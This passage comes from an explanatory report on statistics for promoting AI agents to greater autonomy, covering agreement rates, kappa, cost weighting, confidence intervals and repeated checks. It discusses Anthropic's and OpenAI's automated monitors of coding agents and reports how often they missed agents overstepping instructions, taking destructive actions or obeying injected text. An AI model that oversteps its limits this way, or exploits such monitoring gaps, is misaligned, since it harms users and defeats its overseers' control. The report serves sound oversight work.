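Promoting the agent is worthwhile even if it is only about as accurate as the retailer's staff, as long as it saves hours of work. But finding no significant difference between the two doesn't show that they are equally good, because almost any difference could go undetected in a small enough sample.

A *non-inferiority test* deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. The retailer first fixes a margin, the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. It then presumes that the agent is worse than the staff by at least that much, and promotes the agent only if the data rule this out. In practice it calculates a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for the agent's lead and checks that the lower end lies above minus the margin. For paired decisions, the approximate standard error is

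√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the lead. With b = 30, c = 20 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.7 points and the interval runs from −0.4 to +2.4 points. If the retailer set a margin of one point, the agent passes. The same 50 disagreements that failed to show the agent was better are enough to show that it is not worse by a full point.

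An agent that is exactly as accurate as the staff can still fail the test if the sample is too small. If the agent and the staff are each right in 25 of their disagreements, the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −1.4 to +1.4 points, which is too wide for a one-point margin. The retailer would need about 1,900 cases rather than 1,000.

The retailer must justify the margin in terms of money or harm. If it handles 1,000 small refunds a month, a one-point drop in accuracy means ten more errors, or about £200 at £20 each. Reviewers would spend nearly 17 hours approving every proposal at a minute each, so accepting the extra errors to save that time looks reasonable. The retailer must choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it can always find one that the agent passes.

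The replacement bound is in effect a non-inferiority argument, because it limits how much worse the agent can be than the reviewer. If the true agreement rate is at least 99%, the agent can be at most one point worse, which satisfies a one-point margin without adjudication. At 95%, the agent could be up to five points worse, and adjudicating the disagreements narrows that range.

The non-inferiority test, like the bound, only compares the agent with the reviewers. The agent passes just as easily in the last row of the table of shared errors, where it is right only 79% of the time. The retailer should therefore also set a minimum accuracy and use the random sample of agreed cases to check that the agent meets it.

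### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic wanted to know whether its automated check on Claude Code was at least as safe as an average user approving requests by hand. This is a non-inferiority question, although the company did not specify a margin. It ran an experiment with paid testers and also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

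A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, from changes the user could easily undo to disasters such as leaking a company's entire source code (10). Damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The earlier figures, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check, are for unrequested harm at level 7 or above. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

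These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions of each kind. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones, 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 5,000 automated ones, 2.4% would be 120. The automated mode would then have the lower percentage but nearly twice as many harmful sessions. It would have more harmful sessions whenever the systems flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They may well flag them more often, since Anthropic reports that the automated mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, and a longer session has more chances to be flagged. The percentages also leave out harm in sessions that nobody flagged, which is the selective labels problem again. Users' freedom to choose their own mode, noted earlier, further biases the comparison.

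Model grading adds the problem of shared errors. If the grader overlooks the same kinds of harm as the automated check, it will miss the actions that the check wrongly allowed, and the automated mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grader. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers tests of agents for data leaks and fraud, reports the share of tasks on which human and model graders disagreed about whether the agent passed. That figure leaves out cases that the human graders marked as not assessable, which are often the hardest. Anthropic also gives no counts for the flagged sessions, so nobody else can calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

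For a stronger comparison, researchers could randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other, then have people who don't know the mode grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. Serious harm is probably so rare in ordinary sessions that the sample would have to be very large.

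## Rare, costly errors behind a high agreement rate

Even if the retailer's reviewers are right every time, an agent that nearly always agrees with them can still lose the retailer a lot of money, because a £20 mistake and a £5,000 mistake each count as one disagreement in the agreement rate.

### Two agents, the same invoices

The retailer wants an agent to decide which supplier invoices to pay. In a trial of 1,000 invoices, 970 are routine and 30 are fraudulent. Wrongly holding back a routine invoice costs about £20 in phone calls and late fees, while paying a fraudulent one costs £5,000. Accounts staff pay all the routine invoices and refuse all the fraudulent ones. Two agents assess the same invoices.

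| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices held back | 5 of 970 | 50 of 970 |
| Fraudulent invoices paid | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Agreement with staff | 98.5% | 95% |
| Cost of errors | £50,100 | £1,000 |

Agent A makes less than a third as many errors as agent B, but its errors cost 50 times as much. Agent A would still qualify for promotion under a threshold of more than 95% agreement, like the Cloud Security Alliance's, and agent B would not.

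To compare agents by cost, the retailer can divide its decisions into categories. For each category, let p be its share of all decisions, e the agent's error rate within it, and c the average cost of an error. Then

expected loss per decision = the sum of p × e × c over all categories

Agent A's expected error cost per case is (0.97 × 5/970 × £20) + (0.03 × 10/30 × £5,000) = £0.10 + £50, or £50.10. Agent B's is £1.

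When the reviewers are always right, the disagreement rate is the same sum with every cost set to 1, so it gives the number of errors but not their total cost. At 98.5% agreement, 15 errors in 1,000 decisions would cost £300 if they were all delays and £75,000 if they were all frauds. The replacement bound gives £75,000 as the maximum, and agent A's errors cost two-thirds of that.

Irreversible actions also seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million agent actions on the company's public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still agree with a perfect reviewer 99.2% of the time. The 0.8% is rough, because a language model classified the actions and some may have been simulations. Many irreversible actions are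 also trivial, but Anthropic warns that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

An agent that paid every invoice without reading it would agree with the accounts staff on 97% of them. Its agreement rate would be higher than agent B's, but it would cost the retailer £150,000. Like an agent that rejects every conference paper, it would match people's decisions only by always giving the most common answer.

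*Chance agreement* is the rate at which two people would match if each gave their answers at random, in their usual proportions. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far they do better than that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the agent that pays everything, chance agreement is (0.97 × 1) + (0.03 × 0) = 97%. Observed agreement is also 97%, so kappa is zero.

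This makes kappa good for detecting an agent that has learned only the common answer, but it doesn't help us choose between agents A and B. Agent A pays 975 invoices, so its chance agreement is 94.65% and its kappa is 0.72. Agent B pays 920, which gives a chance agreement of 89.48% and a kappa of 0.52. Agent A scores higher despite losing £50,100 because the formula for kappa has no term for cost.

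Kappa can also be very low when two people agree on nearly everything. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) calculated kappa for invented sets of 100 cases, including three sets with 90% agreement.

| Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 |

Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*, and it also occurs in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 medical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly all the answers were "individuals". In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, scores for the form of summaries matched exactly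 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11.

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is at fault when it is low despite high agreement. Zec and colleagues recommend replacing it with AC1, and Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic. Both measures stay close to the observed agreement when one answer dominates. But *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that no measure can easily be reliable in a group whose members are nearly all alike. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares AI systems from different companies, found 95.1% agreement where chance alone would give 93.0%. It treats the resulting kappa of 0.29 as the less misleading figure.

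For promotion decisions, Kraemer's side has the better case. The agent that pays every invoice scores 0.97 on both AC1 and the B-statistic, so a retailer that adopted either one to escape the paradox would promote an agent that does no checking. But a low kappa doesn't prove that an agent is bad, because the record may contain too few refusals to show whether the agent can recognise a fraud. If neither the staff nor the agent ever refuses an invoice, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Jarmak describes the same result for two automated graders that pass everything.

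Jarmak also points out that kappas are not comparable between streams of work where the proportion of each answer differs. The same kappa threshold would therefore mean something different for refunds, invoices and account closures.

Reporting the results for each answer separately is more informative, as two of the statisticians who described the paradox proposed in 1990. Agent A refuses 67% of the frauds and pays 99.5% of the routine invoices. Agent B refuses all of the frauds and pays 94.8% of the routine invoices. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging two such rates when choosing an automated judge of AI systems' behaviour, because the average doesn't depend on how common each answer is.

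| | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98.5% | 0.72 | 83.1% | £50,100 |
| Agent B | 95% | 0.52 | 97.4% | £1,000 |
| Agent that pays everything | 97% | 0 | 50% | £150,000 |

Balanced accuracy puts these three agents in the right order, but it doesn't measure cost either. Averaging the two rates treats one paid fraud as costing as much as about 32 delayed invoices (970 ÷ 30), when here it costs as much as 250. An agent that paid a single fraud and made no other mistake would score 98.3%, higher than agent B, but would lose five times as much as B.

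### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI separated these two kinds of evidence when it tested Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. When Auto-review is on, a separate AI agent approves or refuses those requests.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent the other 720 to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The same seven refusals give an approval rate of 99.0% if one counts only the reviewed actions and 99.93%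 if one also counts the 9,280 that needed no approval.

OpenAI tested whether Auto-review would obstruct users by running it on a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them, which is good evidence that it rarely blocks harmless work. But a program that approved everything would have scored 100%, so the result provides no evidence that Auto-review can recognise danger.

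OpenAI tested Auto-review separately on dangerous requests, using synthetic ones because its own traffic contains too few. Auto-review refused 90.3% of *overeager* actions, in which an agent transfers data that the user didn't mean to share, weakens security or does something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of a different set, in which outside text was meant to make the agent run harmful code or reveal secrets. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the missed cases too minor to need a refusal.

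OpenAI reported these results for its own product and did not give the number of cases behind each percentage. But they show how little a general agreement rate would reflect a change in safety. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous and both main rates hold, Auto-review would refuse about 900 harmless requests and approve about 10 dangerous ones, so it would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.1% of the time. If an update then halved the needless refusals and doubled the dangerous approvals, agreement would rise to 99.5%, and a dashboard that tracked only agreement would show an improvement.

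Whether ten dangerous approvals are tolerable depends on how much damage each would do and how common dangerous requests are in practice. Synthetic cases can't establish how common they are, because OpenAI chose how many to create. Trębacz and colleagues say nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

### Separate thresholds and cost weights

The retailer could set a threshold for each category based on the cost of errors in that category. If it will accept a loss of £1 per decision from each kind of error, the highest error rate it can allow in a category is £1 ÷ (p × c).

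| | Share of decisions | Cost of an error | Highest error rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | £20 | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Fraudulent | 3% | £5,000 | 0.67% | 33.3% | 0% |

Agent B's error rate on routine invoices is exactly at the limit, and agent A's error rate on fraudulent invoices is fifty times the limit. But the results don't establish that agent B's error rate on fraudulent invoices is below 0.67%. Even an agent that makes no errors on 30 fraudulent invoices could have a much higher error rate than that, and the retailer would need to test it on several hundred to be reasonably sure.

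Another way is to keep one overall figure and weight each disagreement by its cost. In Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, every correction adds 1 to the count. If each correction instead added what the error would have cost if left uncorrected, the correction rate would become an average loss per output, and the ceiling would be an amount of money.

This requires someone to estimate the costs, but a rough estimate is often enough. Agent B is cheaper than agent A whenever a paid fraud costs more than £90, so the retailer doesn't need to know whether the true figure is £3,000 or £7,000. Estimates are harder for harms that have no agreed price, such as a leak of customers' data. A cost-weighted rate also varies more than a simple count. Over 1,000 invoices, one more missed fraud adds £5 to the loss per decision, as much as 250 more delays would. An agent's result may therefore depend on whether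 a single difficult fraud arrived during the trial.

A more basic problem with categories based on fraud is that the retailer can't give an agent autonomy over routine invoices alone, because telling them from fraudulent ones is the agent's job. The retailer can measure errors on fraudulent invoices only after the trial, but it knows at the time whether the agent wants to pay or hold each invoice. Agent B held 80 invoices, 30 of them fraudulent and 50 by mistake, and made no errors among the 920 it paid. The retailer could let agent B make payments without review and have staff check the invoices it wants to hold. At four minutes each, the 80 checks would take a little over five hours and remove the whole £1,000 loss. The same arrangement would do little for agent A, whose expensive errors are among the invoices it pays.

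*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much to review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how much unreviewed errors cause further errors. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm h exceeds the review cost r, and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, the harm per action grows with autonomy, and the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (r − h) ÷ 2βh, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions unreviewed. The share falls to 8% when the harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero when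 the harm exceeds the review cost.

The formula can mislead if h is an average over very different actions. At £20 an hour, a four-minute check costs £1.33. Agent B's expected harm is £1 per invoice, so with β at zero, no invoice is worth reviewing under the formula. But the expected harm is £12.50 for each invoice the agent holds back and nothing for each one it pays. If the formula is applied separately to held and paid invoices, the 80 held ones are worth checking, which costs £107 in staff time and saves £1,000. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so the saving would be smaller if tired staff missed some.

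### Building test cases for rare errors

A random sample of ordinary work contains few of the cases that matter most. Jarmak describes a stream of 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, so missing one lowers the estimated detection rate from 100% to 50%. She suggests sampling each group separately, perhaps 40 items from each.

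The results then need reweighting to match the mix of cases in real work. Suppose the retailer tests an agent on 60 routine and 60 fraudulent invoices, and its only mistakes are paying 20 of the fraudulent ones. It agrees with the right answers on 83% of the test. In ordinary work, where 97% of invoices are routine, it would agree on 99%. The retailer needs the share of frauds the agent misses, which is a third, rather than either agreement rate. Under the loss formula, that gives a loss of £50 per decision.

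If the retailer hasn't kept records of 60 past frauds, it can construct test cases. Jarmak recommends testing automated judges with matched pairs of items that differ by one serious defect. The retailer could copy a genuine invoice, change only the supplier's bank account and run both versions in a copy of its payment system. If the agent pays both, it probably isn't checking the account. Such a pair is more informative than an obviously fake invoice, which an agent might refuse because of its strange layout.

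Constructed cases cover only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought of, and a high score on them may just mean that the test was easy. They are better for ruling out agents than for approving them. An agent that pays a third of the constructed frauds shouldn't pay invoices alone, even if it agrees with human reviewers on 99% of live work.

### Actions that always need approval

For some actions, no record an organisation could realistically collect would justify autonomy. Jarmak observes that ruling out a rare but serious failure may take more observations than a system will ever produce. An agent that has deleted customer databases correctly 40 times may still delete the wrong one on the 41st. She therefore recommends permanently requiring human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. Under her own policy, agents may restart services freely but need confirmation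 every time they delete a whole folder or a branch of code.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and whether anyone can undo them. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone. It may also take medium-risk actions, but operators must know about them. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. AWS advises enforcing these rules with software that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. If no reviewer responds in time, the request should go to someone else or fall back to a safe default, which for an invoice would mean holding the payment.

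Some actions should require human approval because they could weaken the controls on an agent's other actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes AI agents that help scientists run large computations. These agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter their own permissions. An estimate of harm based on one damaged file would miss this risk. The agents also need approval to submit a computation, and the developers have not yet given them full autonomy over any class of action.

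Mandatory approval also has limits, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* looks at review times, correction rates, and whether the approval screen shows reviewers the consequences of an action. Keeping the list of mandatory approvals short helps too, but Jarmak raises an old concern from industrial control rooms that people who handle only rare, abnormal cases lose their sense of what normal ones look like. Accounts staff who review suspicious invoices should probably keep processing some ordinary ones too.

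"Permanent" in these rules means that a good record alone isn't enough to remove the requirement. The organisation can still redesign the action and then move it to a lower tier. For example, the retailer could suspend accounts instead of closing them.

### When nobody knows which cases will be costly

All of these repairs depend on knowing where the expensive errors are, and organisations often learn that only after one has happened. The retailer can use warning signs that are visible before payment. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 invoices give new bank details, and those 100 include 24 of the 30 frauds. If staff review all 100, agent A decides the other 900 alone. It still misses a third of the six remaining frauds, which costs £10,000. That is far less than £50,000, but ten times the cost of all agent B's errors.

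Limiting damage takes less foresight. If the agent can't pay more than £500 without approval, no single payment can lose more than £500, whatever the type of fraud. If fraudsters responded with smaller invoices, ten mistakes could still cost up to £5,000, so the retailer would also need a limit on the daily total. Classifying actions by the damage they could do is often easier than predicting which cases will go wrong. The retailer knows that a bank transfer is hard to reverse even if it has never dealt with a fraudulent supplier.

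In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent can also lose its autonomy because the system automatically demotes a skill whose inputs differ too much from familiar ones. This would help if the retailer began to receive invoices in a new currency, but not if a fraudulent invoice closely imitated a real supplier's, because that would look like ordinary work.

Random checks can uncover costly types of error that nobody anticipated, but slowly. If six frauds remain among 900 unreviewed invoices, a random sample of 100 has about an even chance of containing none of them. Jarmak recommends including types of case where the system seems likely to fail, which improves the odds if those guesses are good.

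The safest default is to send anything unclassified to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks the actions on one list, allows those on another and refers everything else to a human. A new kind of payment then needs approval until someone decides otherwise. The lists need enough detail that the gate doesn't hold up safe actions, but not so much that they become hard to maintain. The retailer could start with a short list of allowed actions and add a category once it knows what a mistake there would cost.

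## Small samples, rolling windows and repeated checks

Once the retailer has chosen a category for promotion, such as small refunds, it has to estimate how often the agent agrees with staff in that category. Suppose they agree on 48 of the latest 50 requests. The observed rate is 96%, which passes a threshold of 95%. But the retailer wants to know the true rate, the share of decisions that would match over a very long run of similar requests. The true rate could be well below 96%.

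### How precise an agreement rate is

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The best-known formula, with p as the observed rate and n as the number of cases, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 48 agreements in 50, it gives 90.6% to 101.4%, which includes impossible rates. The formula works badly for small samples with rates near 100%, and promotion rules deal mostly in those. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a change has made an AI agent worse, uses the *Wilson interval* by default:

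[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), where z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for the refund agent runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. *AgentAssay* uses the more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval where it needs a formal guarantee, and for this agent that interval runs from 86.3% to 99.5%. With either interval, the retailer can't rule out that the agent disagrees with staff on one request in eight.

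| Cases | Agreements | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 96% | 80.5% to 99.3% |
| 50 | 48 | 96% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| 200 | 192 | 96% | 92.3% to 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 960 | 96% | 94.6% to 97.0% |

Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the width of the interval. Even 960 agreements in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate slightly below 95%. Nine agreements in ten give an interval from 60% to 98%, so a manager who gives an agent more autonomy after ten cases knows very little about its true agreement rate.

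### When the agent has made no errors

A record with no errors also doesn't prove that an agent never makes them. If its true error rate is e, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate consistent with the clean record at 95% confidence. For small e, this is close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. The retailer therefore needs about 300 cases without an error to show that the error rate is under 1%.

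*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact formula to an agent that earns autonomy through a run of clean approvals. Taneja and Weber also proposed the Digital Apprentice rule. The table adds a row for 1% to their figures.

| Highest tolerable error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Taneja and Weber criticise the common rule of "ten clean approvals", which can't exclude an error rate of 25.9% at 95% confidence. If every possible error rate seemed equally likely before the trial, the chance that the eleventh action fails would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%, rather than 25.9%. But ten cases barely separate good agents from bad ones, since an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of ten clean cases. Taneja and Weber sell a product that controls agents' actions, and they acknowledge that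 its default threshold is still ten.

The 300 cases must all come from the category in question. If refunds over £200 make up 2% of requests, the retailer has to process about 15,000 requests to see 300 of them, which takes 15 months at 1,000 a month. One error raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473, and two raise it to 628. By the same calculation, the invoice agent that paid none of 30 frauds could still have an error rate as high as 9.5% on them. To show that its rate was below the 0.67% limit, it would have to face about 450 frauds without paying any.

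A low error rate per action can also add up to many errors. Taneja and Weber point out that at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unsupervised actions will make five errors on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one.

Small samples limit studies of AI systems in the same way. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) ran a reviewing model twenty times to see how often its verdict changed, and could conclude only that the rate was below about 16%.

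### Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions

The automatic check in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but 9 out of 52 fits best. The 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is then roughly 9% to 30%, and the difference between those rates would probably matter to a company deciding whether to rely on the check. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take about 220 cases.

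The interval is approximate. Anthropic reports that the check's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the same set, but no whole number of misses out of 52 gives that percentage. The reported percentages may be averages over several runs or may have been calculated some other way.

The set is small because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone to notice and label it. Employees had refused some of the actions at the time, and reviewers had flagged the rest afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the check might do better or worse on those. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and compare alternative designs. Systems tend to do better on cases that their developers used for tuning, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher than 17%. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for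 the missing cases or the tuning.

Anthropic also tested the check on a far larger sample of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak private information. The check missed 5.7% of them, for an interval of about 4% to 7%. This estimate is more precise, but Anthropic generated the cases, and it calls the 17% figure "the honest number".

### Checking until the agent passes

These calculations assume that the retailer checks the record once. A dashboard with a rolling window repeats the check after every case, and each check gives an unfit agent another chance to pass by luck.

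Suppose an agent must agree with human reviewers on at least 48 of 50 cases to pass. An agent with a true agreement rate of 90% passes a single check 11% of the time. Over ten separate windows of 50 cases, it passes at least once 69% of the time, because 1 − 0.888¹⁰ = 0.69.

| True agreement rate | Passes one check | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% | 69% |
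| 95% | 54% | more than 99.9% |
| 98% | 92% | more than 99.9% |

A retailer with 1,000 refunds a month handles 500 in two weeks, enough to fill ten separate windows of 50. If it updates the agreement rate after every refund, those 500 refunds contain 451 overlapping windows. These include the ten separate ones, so the chance of a lucky pass is higher than the 69% for those ten alone. Given enough time, the 90% agent is certain to pass.

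Repeated checking greatly weakens the test if an agent needs to pass only once. Suppose half of all agents have a true agreement rate of 98% and half have 90%. Passing a single check raises the chance that an agent is in the 98% group from 50% to 89%, but passing at least one of ten checks raises it only to 59%. GitLab advises asking at regular reviews why a team hasn't yet widened an agent's autonomy. This carries the same risk if each review considers only the latest window, because one good window is then enough for promotion despite earlier failures.

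A counter that restarts has the same weakness. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, each rejection resets the count of clean approvals to zero. They calculate that an agent with a 10% error rate needs 202 approvals on average to achieve 29 clean ones in a row, which they treat as a burden on reviewers. But it also means that such an agent always passes eventually. The 5% limit on lucky passes holds for one run of 29 chosen beforehand, and restarting the count gives the agent as many attempts as it needs. With the default target of ten in a row, an agent that fails a quarter of the time passes after about 67 approvals on average. Restarting delays good agents much less, since one with a 1% error rate needs only about 34 approvals to reach 29 in a row.

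Testing many categories also creates more chances for a wrong promotion. If an organisation tests 100 categories at 95% confidence, and the agent is exactly at the tolerable limit in each, Taneja and Weber expect about five wrong promotions. The number should be lower if the agent is well inside the limit in some categories, where promotion would be right, or far outside it in others, where the agent is less likely to pass by luck.

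### Cases that repeat one another

The formulas also treat every case as independent, but refund requests often arrive in groups. If a courier's van breaks down, ten customers may complain about the same late delivery, and the agent will get all ten cases right or all ten wrong depending on whether it reads the courier's notice correctly. The retailer has then learned about only one problem, although its dashboard counts ten cases. A reviewer's habits and her mood on a particular day also link cases. Jarmak adds technical causes, such as shared stored data and outages at the company that supplies the model.

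Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 50 refunds come from five days, with ten on each, and ρ is 0.2, the effective sample is about 18. An observed rate of 96% then has an interval of roughly 76% to 99%.

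Taneja and Weber searched a public registry of "skills", files of instructions that people write for AI agents. They found 705 skills that every scanner had rated clean but that included an action many organisations forbid, such as downloading a program and running it immediately. One publisher was responsible for 506 of these, having repeated the same installation instruction across its products. Taneja and Weber therefore used the number of publishers, 135, to describe how widespread the practice was.

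The retailer can account for such groups when it calculates its interval. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that detect hazardous actions, using 44 families of related cases. It estimated the uncertainty by drawing 2,000 new samples from its own data, picking whole families at random with replacement, and measuring how much the results varied. Picking individual cases would have made the results look more certain than they were. The retailer could resample whole days, customers or reviewers in the same way. With only five days of data, however, it cannot reliably estimate how much days differ, whatever method it uses, so it should collect cases over more days instead of taking more from each.

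Successive values of a rolling rate overlap heavily, since two neighbouring windows of 50 cases share 49 of them. If the rate stays above 95% for twenty updates in a row, those updates have added only twenty new cases, so they are not twenty separate confirmations.

### Requiring corrections to fall

To guard against chance, Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice rule requires a correction rate that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. But an agent can meet the second condition by chance, without improving. If its true correction rate stays at 10% and each window holds 50 outputs, the later window has fewer corrections than the earlier one 43% of the time. Waiting three windows gives a real improvement more time to appear, but does not reduce the random variation in either rate.

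The condition also harms good agents more than bad ones. The table uses a ceiling of 5%, which allows two corrections in 50, and excludes the optional quality score and the manager's signature.

| Agent's true correction rate | Passes the ceiling | Passes both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Steady at 2% | 92% | 34% |
| Steady at 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fell from 18% to 4% | 68% | 68% |

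The improvement condition rarely stops a bad agent that gets under the ceiling by chance, because that agent almost always had a worse window earlier. A good agent often fails the condition because it had an equally good window earlier. The steady 2% agent is about eight times as likely to pass as the steady 10% agent under the ceiling alone, but only about three times as likely when the improvement condition is added.

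Replacing "lower than" with "no higher than" would let the faultless agent pass and raise the 2% agent's chance to 65%, still well short of 92%. It would be better to drop this condition for promotion and instead have a clear rise in corrections delay promotion while the retailer investigates.

### A lower limit and a fixed number of cases

A promotion rule can allow for sampling error by comparing the target with a lower confidence limit instead of the observed rate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a procedure for approving agents for business use. An agent passes only if a one-sided lower limit, which overestimates the true rate in at most 5% of samples, is at or above the target. For 48 agreements in 50 this limit is 87.9%, so the refund agent would fail even a 90% target. Even 50 out of 50 gives a limit of 94.2%, so a window of 50 cannot show,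 at this level of confidence, that an agent's true agreement rate is above 95%.

The retailer must also decide beforehand how many cases to collect. Jarmak recommends a *power analysis*, which calculates the sample size needed to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose the retailer wants to promote agents with 98% agreement but not those with 95% or less. It could review 234 requests and promote the agent if there are at most six disagreements. An agent with 95% agreement would then pass 5% of the time, and one with 98% would pass 81% of the time. Under the rule of 48 in 50, the 95% agent would pass 54% of the time.

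Staff would need about four hours to approve those 234 requests at a minute each, or nearly 16 hours to decide them blind. At 1,000 refunds a month, the trial lasts about a week. For small refunds, this is a modest amount of time to spend on reducing the chance of a wrong promotion from 54% to 5%.

Chatrath and colleagues also use different cases to set up a system and to approve it. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney damage after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers with confidence below a cut-off would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the cut-off on one group of cases, kept it fixed, and tested the combination of AI and clinician on other groups. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed clinicians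 to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

If a system fails, the result is either "not qualified" or "insufficient evidence", and nobody may adjust the cut-off and try again on the same cases. This is strict, because a retry needs new cases and those cost money. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that an organisation can use the same pilot cases to choose and approve a rule for delegating work, and still cap the chance that the rule falls short of its quality standard. The rule must then stay fixed during use. Reusing the cases works because the procedure accounts for the choice in advance, so the proof does not justify repeatedly adjusting a threshold until the agent passes.

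### Tests that allow repeated looks

A fixed trial can waste time, because twenty cases may be enough to show that an agent is very poor. One way to look early is to divide the permitted risk of a wrong promotion among several checks, but *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on adaptive experiments, warns that this becomes too strict as the number of checks grows. In the refund example, limiting the 90% agent to about a 5% chance of passing at least one of ten checks would require 50 agreements in 50 cases at each check. The 98% agent would then pass each check only 36% of the time.

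Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which *AgentAssay* adapts to AI agents, is more efficient. After every case, it measures how much better the record fits a good agent than a bad one. With the good agent at 98% and the bad one at 95%, it works as follows.

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. For each agreement, add 0.031, the natural logarithm of 0.98 ÷ 0.95.
3. For each disagreement, subtract 0.916, because the logarithm of 0.02 ÷ 0.05 is −0.916.
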